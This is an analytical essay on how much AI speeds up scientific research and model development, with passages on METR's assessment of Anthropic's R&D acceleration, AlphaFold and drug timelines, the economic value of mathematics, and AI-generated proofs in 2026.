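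*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in several fields, including weather prediction and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, but steady progress required computing power to grow exponentially. A millionfold increase in computing power can therefore be the main cause of progress and still improve results far less than a millionfold.

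Computer calculations have replaced much of the slow physical testing in aircraft design. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, which regulators certified in 1982, but only 11 for its 787, because computers could rule out most of the bad ones. Yet the 767 took about four years from launch to certification, while the 787 took more than seven. The 787 was a more ambitious aircraft, with a body made largely of carbon fibre, and Boeing had given much of the work to outside suppliers. The delays came mostly from making and assembling the parts.

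The economic effects of cheap calculation were nonetheless far larger than the wages of human computers in 1940 would have suggested. People found uses for calculation that had nothing to do with the old job, such as word processing, online search and video games. Those industries took decades to appear and also needed screens, networks and cheap memory. If automated mathematics has a similar effect, its largest uses may be in work that no mathematician does today. But calculation became valuable partly because its results were immediately useful in business and engineering, which isn't true of most theorems.

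### When many steps become cheaper together

In all these cases, machines improved one step or a few, and people had to find ways around whatever remained slow. A technology that improves many steps together could behave differently. If weaving had become cheaper as quickly as spinning did before 1800, and raw cotton had stayed at its old price, the cloth would have cost about 21 shillings instead of 31. Raw cotton would then have made up more than half of the price and become the next bottleneck. Raw cotton did eventually become cheap, partly because of the cotton gin of 1793, which separated the fibre from the seeds, and the forced labour of enslaved people in the American South.

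According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the economist Robert Fogel found that railways had little effect on American growth because canals and roads were nearly as good. Such cases, like Charles Jones's comparison to electricity, are weaker evidence about AI that can do research itself. Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. Historians have also mostly studied inventions that succeeded, so five famous cases can't tell us how often a cheap input leads to a new industry.

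The history of the power loom suggests which delays AI might shorten. Nearly 40 years passed between Cartwright's idea in 1784 and a loom, in 1822, that would have been profitable even if weavers' wages had not been unusually high. Power looms took about another 25 years to go from making 10% of British cotton cloth to making 95%. AI that could invent and test designs quickly might have cut the first period to a few years. The second depended on building mills, steam engines and a quarter of a million looms, and better ideas would have shortened it only by making those things quicker and cheaper to build.

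## What has AI's speed-up of single research tasks done to whole projects?

Scientists who use AI report saving almost a full working day each week, but nobody has yet shown that their projects finish correspondingly sooner. The best measurements of a whole process come from the AI company Anthropic, whose staff informally estimate that AI makes their own work about twelve times faster, while its models have been improving roughly twice as fast as before.

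### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers identified the scientific work in a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, and surveyed over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. On average they report saving almost seven hours a week, and most of that time goes back into research.

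In a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. These figures come from *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders.

The seven hours saved are 17.5% of a 40-hour week. If a project were limited only by a scientist's own time, it would go 1.21 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the project also spent half its time waiting for experiments that AI doesn't shorten, it would go only 1.10 times as fast. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the saved time checking AI's work. If checking took two of the seven hours, the speed-up without the wait for experiments would fall from 1.21 to 1.14 times.

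A shortage of testing would produce a growing backlog. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its scientists think of from ten to twenty. The laboratory can still test only ten, so it gains only by choosing better hypotheses. If it tests the half its scientists rank highest, and their ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the hypotheses' actual quality, the average tested hypothesis improves by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a real gain but far less than a doubling. However, scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and the survey has no earlier round to compare with.

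How scientists use AI also suggests that the slow stages have changed least. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Hall (2026) writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with laboratory work. Researchers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) expect testing to become a bigger problem as AI agents propose more hypotheses.

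These studies mostly observe how scientists use AI, not how many discoveries they make, and they come from companies that sell the systems. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions but relies on scenarios for the effect on discovery itself. In OpenAI's study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

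### AlphaFold and drug development

Few research tasks have come as close to being completely solved as working out the shape of a protein, which can take months or years in a laboratory. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold, according to a summary of Google's 2026 developer conference on daily.dev.

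AlphaFold has helped with research steps close to structure prediction. In 2023, a team led by the company Insilico Medicine used a predicted structure to look for molecules that bind to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Within 30 days of choosing the protein, and after making only seven molecules, the team had found one that bound to it. In 2024, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched for molecules that bind to two other proteins, and their success rate was about the same with AlphaFold's structures as with laboratory structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Those scientists may have been more productive anyway, but the finding suggests that good predictions can make some experiments more worthwhile.

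The effect on finished drugs is much harder to see. A widely used 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly divides the development of a typical drug as follows:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding a first molecule that acts on the target | 1 |
| Improving the molecule | 3.5 |
| Tests before human trials | 1 |
| Human trials | 6.5 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 |

If AlphaFold made the whole first stage instant, developing a drug would take 12.5 years instead of 13.5, which is 1.08 times as fast. Even if AI eliminated everything before human trials, development would be only 1.7 times as fast.

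Most drug candidates also fail. In the same model, about 12% of those that enter human trials reach the market, and only 34% pass the second phase, which usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works. Raising that 34% to 50% would produce 47% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. AlphaFold helps only indirectly with this problem, because a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will cure the disease.

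By early 2026, regulators had approved no drug that owed its discovery to AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, had hoped to begin its first human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the target to the end of 2026. It is too early to judge AlphaFold's eventual value, since on the model's timetable a drug that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2021 would reach patients around 2034. But nearly solving one early step didn't noticeably shorten the later ones within five years.

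### More papers without more progress?

AI could also speed up a part of science that isn't limiting progress. The number of scientific papers rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by several measures progress stayed level or slowed. In a 2025 essay, *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this the production-progress paradox. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

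One bottleneck is attention. Johan Chu and James Evans found that when a field publishes more papers, citations concentrate on those that are already famous, which makes it harder for new ideas to catch on. Another bottleneck is quality control. Kapoor and Narayanan found hundreds of papers with "leakage", an error in which information from the test data gets into an AI model's training and makes its predictions look better than they are. If scientists use tools they understand poorly, such errors could spread faster than anyone corrects them.

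Early evidence supports part of this argument. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that scientists posted roughly a third to 60% more preprints after they appeared to start using language models, depending on the archive. Polished writing also became a worse guide to quality, which makes reviewing harder. The study that found AI users published three times as many papers, on a slightly narrower range of topics, provides similar evidence.

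A flat rate of progress doesn't show that the extra research was useless, because ideas have been getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research effort had risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s without any rise in productivity growth. If research effort had stayed at its 1930s level, growth might have fallen close to zero. On this view, AI that adds real research effort makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, even if the long-run trend looks flat.

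This answer applies to research effort but not to papers themselves, because a paper that nobody reads or checks adds nothing, however hard ideas are to find. AI would also have to help read, reproduce and check results. It already does so in mathematics, where a computer can check a complete proof, but in most of science someone still has to repeat the experiment. This is a reason to measure results instead of papers, which is easier in AI research than in most other fields.

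### How much faster does Anthropic improve its models?

METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, investigated Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

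The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version of that announcement gave a central estimate slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it matters to Anthropic because a doubling caused by AI is one of the thresholds in its safety policy. In its *Review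 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

#### Is the acceleration real?

The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores that came with its Mythos Preview model in spring 2026. A company may tune its models to the tests it uses itself, which would exaggerate the jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam used Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, to adjust Mythos Preview's score for comparison with public results. The essay also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been unusually large. If extra computing power caused the jump, progress could slow again.

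METR's later data partly resolve this. If Anthropic's index overstates the scores of Anthropic's models by a constant amount, the scores still rise at the right speed, so tuning could create a false acceleration only if it increased over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the trend. But Anthropic's later unreleased models continue the faster pace, and adding the newest results raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

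Naam's concern still has some merit. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration would be smaller than 1.9.

#### Twelve times faster work, twice the progress

The twelvefold figure has a much weaker basis than the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, says it comes from informal self-reports by Anthropic staff about their use of internal models. It is also a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier fourfold claim, says a gain that large would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including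 time spent in meetings and thinking. The essay called a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

Amdahl's law can still show what would reconcile the two figures. If AI makes the work it affects twelve times as fast and the whole process S times as fast, the share of the original time spent on work that stays at its old speed is (12/S − 1) ÷ 11.

| Estimate of the overall speed-up | S | Share that stays at its old speed |
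|---|---|---|
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 69% |
| Main estimate, counting only the 80% due to AI | 1.72 | 54% |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 48% |
| Exact doubling | 2 | 45% |
| Top of the 95% range | 2.8 | 30% |

The estimated share of the process left unaffected depends little on the size of the gain staff report. An exact doubling implies a share of 40% if the gain is sixfold and 50% if it is unlimited. The doubling therefore can't confirm their figure of twelve.

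If the twelvefold gain covers all of the employees' work, the unaffected part must be something other than people, mainly computing. Cotra reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A model's capability grows through more computing for training and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of that growth, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three. If researchers and experimental computing matter equally and σ is 1, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra suggests that the gain may now need to be about tenfold.

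That calculation assumes fairly mild bottlenecks. If σ between researchers and experimental computing were 1/2, even unlimited research labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress while computing grew as before. Tripling the pace would also require much more computing for experiments.

#### The role of computing power

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it.

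Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing. The split assumes that extra computing doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli tested this assumption and found that AI would account for the full 80% only if the cost of additional computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

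The two ways of assigning credit measure different losses. If Anthropic lost its AI assistants, it would also have less reason to run so many experiments, so much of the 36% might disappear too. If it kept the assistants but couldn't get more computing for experiments, it would lose only the 36%. As in Benjamin Jones's model, the large gain comes from automating one input and then moving resources to the other.

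METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR's view doesn't contradict Tadepalli's, since a company with enough money can keep buying more computing power when it runs short.

#### Eight times as much code

Human attention may be another limit. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good as before and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the note.

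The comments below Kwa's note explain what an eightfold increase in code could mean. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and each line of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, researchers could spend twice as much time on the other work and produce twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means that coding took at least seven eighths of the time, that the other work needed per line isn't fixed, or that much of the new code adds little. A team that tests many more product ideas but finds good ones no more often would fit the last case.

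*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so the slow stage, review, changed along with the fast one. The study also found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, which makes it less likely that output rose only because the company hired more productive people.

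### Measuring progress without a control group

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI helps at all. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of time saved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of a factor of 3 but an increase in the value of their work of only a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR has also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

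A new trial with better tools didn't settle the matter, for reasons explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time people spent on a task while they supervised several agents at once.

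Anthropic has no control group either. Its past pace shows how fast it improved before AI helped much, but not how fast it would have improved in 2026 with the same new chips, staff and revenue but without AI assistance. One year is also too short to separate a level effect from a growth effect. If AI let researchers work through a stock of postponed experiments, progress could double for a year and then slow down. Cotra calculates that if the gains compound instead, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

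Comparisons like these can show that a large gain at one task hasn't yet produced an equally large gain in the whole project. They can't show which stage is responsible, because whenever the task's gain is larger than the project's, Amdahl's law can be made to fit by assuming the right share of the work was unaffected. To test the law, a laboratory would have to record how long each stage took before it adopted AI, predict the speed of the whole project with AI, and compare the prediction with the result.

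Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Regular figures on how computing power is divided would let outsiders check Tadepalli's argument directly. Where nobody will work without AI, researchers could vary the slow input instead. A company could give randomly chosen teams twice as much computing power for experiments, or a university could give some laboratories extra technicians. If those groups finished their projects much sooner than the others, the extra resources would have relieved a bottleneck.

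## How does mathematics reach the economy, and how large is its share?

American universities spend about $1.2 billion a year on research in mathematics and statistics, or roughly 0.1% of the country's spending on research and development. Deloitte's *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2013) attributed 16% of British output to mathematics. The two figures count different activities, and neither measures what the economy would gain from more theorems. This distinction matters for forecasts about AI, which has advanced further in mathematics than in sciences where researchers have to wait for experiments.

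### Three kinds of mathematics

Working out how air flows over a wing can involve three activities that people call mathematics. A mathematician may try to prove that the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. An engineer chooses a simplified version of the equations that suits the wing and decides how to represent turbulence. A computer then does billions of multiplications to find the lift. Engineers designed airliners this way for decades without that proof.

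Governments and universities pay for most theorem proving, because theorems are hard to sell. Companies and public agencies pay for models through the wages of engineers, statisticians and analysts. For example, banks use statistical models to estimate whether a customer will repay a loan, and drug companies hire statisticians to design clinical trials. People and organizations pay for routine calculation when they buy computers. About 3% of American business income goes to computers in Jones and Tonetti's data, though much of what computers do is store and move information.

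Producing a theorem also involves work other than proving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, distinguishes solving problems from building concepts. Bessis's second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book.

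Universities have mostly rewarded mathematicians for proving theorems. According to Bessis, this worked because a mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost always found a new concept along the way. If an AI proved theorems without creating useful concepts, the number of solved problems could rise much faster than mathematicians' understanding.

### What mathematics research costs

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, asks universities each year what they spend on research. The table uses 2024 figures from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

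| Field | Spending ($ billion) | Share paid by business |
|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 38.5 | 8.2% |
| Engineering | 19.3 | 6.6% |
| Computer and information sciences | 4.0 | 4.8% |
| Physics | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.2 | 1.0% |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Humanities | 0.9 | 2.1% |

Mathematics and statistics account for 1% of university research spending. The federal government pays for 62% of this research and universities pay for 28%. Business pays $12 million, less than the $20 million it spends on university research in the humanities.

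Universities do only a small part of American research. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that total U.S. R&D spending rose to $993 billion in 2024. University mathematics research accounts for about 0.12% of that total and about 0.004% of GDP.

These figures are too low, but mathematics probably still accounts for a small share of research spending. The university survey covers only what NCSES (2025) calls "separately accounted-for" research. If a professor spends part of a normal salaried week on a proof and no research budget records the time, the survey may miss it. This matters more in mathematics than in fields that need laboratories, because most of the cost of mathematics is people's time. If 15,000 professors each did $40,000 of unrecorded research a year, that would add $600 million, about half the official figure. The survey also leaves out mathematicians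 at companies and intelligence agencies. But even if the true cost were three times the official one, it would be only 0.35% of all American research spending.

Official figures for the federal contribution also differ. Universities report spending $727 million of federal money on mathematics and statistics in 2024. NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development, and R&D* shows that agencies committed $585 million to the field that year, down from $671 million in 2023. Universities often spend money a year or more after an agency commits it, and they may classify the same project differently than the agency does.

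The number of research mathematicians is harder to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 2,000 mathematicians, because it classifies professors as teachers. It counts roughly 50,000 people who teach mathematics at colleges and universities, but many of them do little research. Even if all 50,000 were researchers, they would make up about 0.03% of American workers.

### How Deloitte reached 16%

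Deloitte carried out its study for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds much of Britain's mathematics research. The calculation for 2010 had three steps:

1. Deloitte went through the more than 350 occupations in official statistics and chose 70 in which people do mathematical research or directly use tools that came from it.
2. It decided how much of each occupation to count. It included all 327,500 software professionals and all 22,600 pilots and flight engineers, but only 10% of doctors, 5% of marketing managers and no nurses. The total was 2.8 million jobs, or about 10% of British employment.
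3. It worked out which industries these people worked in and used a model of the economy to convert their jobs into output. The result was £208 billion.

When Deloitte added the output of suppliers and of the businesses where all these people spent their wages, the total rose to £556 billion, more than 40% of the British economy.

Later studies in other countries used similar methods. Deloitte's 2014 study of the Netherlands attributed about 30% of national income to mathematics, including effects on suppliers and household spending. French studies put the share at 15% of GDP in 2015 and 18% in 2022. These numbers depend heavily on which jobs the researchers include. A country's figure rises when it hires more programmers, even if it produces no new mathematics.

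The method also counts what other inputs produce as output from mathematics. Deloitte attributes £16 billion of output to 56,200 jobs in the drug industry, or about £285,000 per job. Much of that must come from laboratories, patents and the work of chemists. Across all the jobs Deloitte counted, output per worker was about £74,000, while the average wage was about £44,000. In competitive markets, the wage is a better measure of what one more worker adds, but even the wage pays for much more than mathematical skill.

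Deloitte deliberately did not try to separate mathematics from other disciplines. An engineer needs physics, English and electricity as well as mathematics. If four studies used this method, one for each input, each could attribute the engineer's entire output to its own input, and the shares for the whole economy could add up to well over 100%.

To measure a gain, a study has to compare the economy with how it would be if mathematics were different. Deloitte decided that "a detailed counterfactual case was not necessary" because mathematics is so deeply embedded in economic activity, but that makes the comparison more important. The 16% figure doesn't measure the effect of removing mathematics or of adding to it, since a modern economy would lose far more than 16% of its output without any mathematics and might gain almost nothing from 10% more theorems.

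The result also depends on how far back the study looks. Deloitte points out that mathematics seems to contribute more to the economy when researchers count older discoveries. Builders still use Pythagoras's theorem, which is more than 2,000 years old. Nobody has to prove it again, so faster research can't make it more useful.

Some parts of the study come closer to measuring a particular use of mathematics. Deloitte cites an estimate that analysing large data sets added £25.1 billion to the British economy in 2011, about 2% of output. The estimate comes from SAS, which sells data analysis software, and mostly reflects building and using models, which companies already pay for.

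### From theorem to invention

The usual argument for funding pure mathematics is that abstract results can become useful much later. Deloitte mentions two of the best-known cases, Carl Friedrich Gauss's number theory and Johann Radon's 1917 formula. In both cases, the mathematics was only one of several things the eventual product needed.

#### Number theory and encryption

In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA system, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. The recipient publishes a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone can use this number to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires a second number that is easy to calculate only for someone who knows the primes. A theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 guarantees that the original message comes back, and the calculations use the arithmetic of remainders that Gauss set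 out in 1801.

The mathematics had therefore been available for well over a century. RSA also needed the idea of a public key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published in 1976, and computers that could handle numbers hundreds of digits long. It became commercially important in the 1990s, when people began to shop online. Its security depends on the two primes being hard to find, and companies adopted it without a proof that they are.

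#### Radon's formula and medical scanning

Radon's formula shows how to reconstruct the inside of an object from measurements along many straight lines through it. A CT scanner does this with X-rays. The physicist Allan Cormack solved the same problem and published his solution in 1963 without knowing about Radon's paper. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built a scanner that produced its first image of a patient's brain in 1971.

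Scanning wasn't possible until there were sensitive detectors and computers that could process thousands of measurements. One of Hounsfield's early experiments took nine days to scan a single object. Radon's theorem wasn't the bottleneck, since Cormack worked out the mathematics again when he needed it.

#### Compressed sensing and faster MRI

Mathematics can reach a product much sooner when most of the product already exists. Between 2004 and 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that a computer can reconstruct many images from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. The method is called compressed sensing. Hospitals already had MRI machines, but patients had to lie still for a long time while the machines took measurements. In 2017, American regulators cleared MRI products that used compressed sensing to shorten scans.

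That took a little over a decade, compared with 54 years for Radon's formula. No one had to invent a new machine, but engineers still had to redesign the scans and make the reconstruction fast enough for doctors to use, and manufacturers needed approval.

#### How far is mathematics from patents?

Famous cases can't show how often theorems become useful, because people rarely write histories of the ones that don't. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) instead studied 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers. They defined a paper's distance from patents as the smallest number of citations connecting it to one. If a patent cites a paper directly, that paper has a distance of 1, and the papers it cites have a distance of 2 unless a patent cites them directly.

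Of the papers cited by at least one other paper, 80% were connected to a later patent in this way, and 61% of patents were connected to earlier research. The distance was typically two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while nanotechnology and computer hardware were among the nearest.

A long distance suggests that other researchers have to do a lot of work before a theorem becomes part of an invention. A mathematician's result might first help a theoretical physicist, then a materials scientist and then an engineer who applies for a patent.

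Citations can overstate or understate how much inventions depend on mathematics, though. A paper may cite another out of courtesy, so a citation doesn't show that the invention needed the earlier result. Important uses of mathematics can also go uncited or unpatented. Engineers who use Euler's theorem have no reason to cite Euler, and many companies keep useful algorithms secret instead of patenting them. Mathematicians also tend to cite fewer papers than biologists do, which leaves fewer citation chains linking theorems to patents.

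### Theorems are free to use

Hulten's rule and the formula for an input that becomes free both assume that buyers pay an input's marginal value, or what one more unit is worth to them. This is reasonable for electricity, because a factory keeps buying it until another dollar's worth would add less than a dollar to its output.

Nobody buys theorems this way, because anyone can use a published proof for free, and one company's use doesn't limit another's. Suppose a theorem costs $200,000 to prove and saves each of 1,000 companies $10,000 a year. It is worth $10 million a year, but spending statistics record only the one-time cost of $200,000. No single company would have paid for the proof, because each gains too little in a year and could wait for another to pay.

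Governments pay for mathematics partly for this reason, but they have no market price to guide how much they buy. The 0.12% share therefore measures what society pays mathematicians and may greatly understate what an additional theorem is worth.

Companies that use published science capture some of its value. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) tests the argument that competition should remove any lasting advantage because rivals can read the same papers. It compares the value of patents that are closer to science with the value of those farther away. In a working-paper version, Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer find that companies appear to capture more value when they use science, because it leads to more novel inventions. But this value becomes profit for the company that holds the patent. The mathematician several steps away usually gets none of it, so it doesn't raise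 measured spending on mathematics.

#### How large could the correction be?

Estimates for research as a whole give a rough idea of the error. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated in 2020 that a dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 to society on average, and possibly more than $20. If university mathematics returned $20 per dollar, a year's spending on it would eventually yield about $23 billion, or 0.08% of annual American GDP. To reach 1% of GDP, it would have to return about $250 per dollar.

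Mathematics could have a return that high. The average for all innovation includes a lot of product development, whose benefits are narrower than those of a widely used theorem. A few results, such as those behind RSA, may have repaid the cost of decades of research. Mathematics also benefits every country, while the calculation compares those benefits with American GDP alone. Still, anyone who expects new theorems to affect the economy much needs a reason to think they are worth hundreds of times their cost.

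The historical average could also be a poor guide to the value of the next theorem. Anyone can already use Euler's theorem, Radon's formula and the rest of published mathematics for free, and much of the value that studies attribute to mathematics comes from this existing stock. Mathematicians may have proved many of the most useful results first, in which case the next thousand could be worth much less than the last thousand. But if they have concentrated on problems they find beautiful, there may be useful ones that nobody has tried hard to solve.

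Bessis calls pure mathematics a "tiny market" for AI, much smaller than the market for science and technology that use mathematics. Bessis would have built tools for the larger market and struggled to understand why investors were putting so much money into theorem-proving startups. Low revenue from selling proofs doesn't show that proofs have little value to society, for the same reason that low spending doesn't. But it does mean that companies will have to sell to engineers and scientists if they want to earn much from mathematics itself.

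Even a free result can raise output only after someone learns that it exists, understands it and sees how it applies to a practical problem. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues on more than four decades of company data. They found that companies were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and were still turning ideas into growth about as well. They attributed the slowdown in growth to trends that affected all companies, whatever their ideas.

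EIG suggests that one of those trends may be the slower spread of ideas from leading companies to the rest, though Fort and colleagues didn't test that explanation. AI could help by finding a relevant theorem for an engineer who has never heard of it and explaining how to use it. That would make existing mathematics more valuable without anyone proving anything new.

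## Would automating mathematics transform growth?

If machines proved every theorem for free, American research would probably speed up by no more than about 2%. If they did all formal reasoning for free, including programming, modelling and data analysis, research could more than double in speed. AI made enormous progress in mathematics in 2026. Forecasts of how this will affect growth differ mainly because some people see only better theorem proving, while others see a sign that machines will soon do all formal reasoning.

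### What AI had proved by December 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company considers 63% of the problems fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. It supplied complete proofs for 42% of the problems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematical research.

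The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who worked with the company's Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

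Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had seen this question since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On November 24, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which mathematicians had sought for decades.

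In the October project, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved only roughly 9% of them. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that none of the October results brings P versus NP any closer to a solution.

When AI does succeed, the proofs are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole project cost at most about $4 million, or 0.3% of what American universities spend on mathematics in a year.

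### What the new algorithms change in working software

A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones, MRI scanners and weather models all depend on it. Since the 1960s, the standard method has needed about n × log n steps for n measurements. OpenAI's October algorithm needs slightly fewer, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. With that exponent, the algorithm would save about one step in three trillion for a billion measurements, even with no extra overhead.

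Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains an algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. It arranges the data in a grid with many dimensions, one for each of several prime numbers, and does small Fourier transforms along all the dimensions at once. This turns much of the work into batches of a simpler operation, which take slightly less computation together than one at a time. The saving appears only when the batches are enormous. Buterin describes most of AI's recent algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they are faster only for inputs far larger than anyone has.

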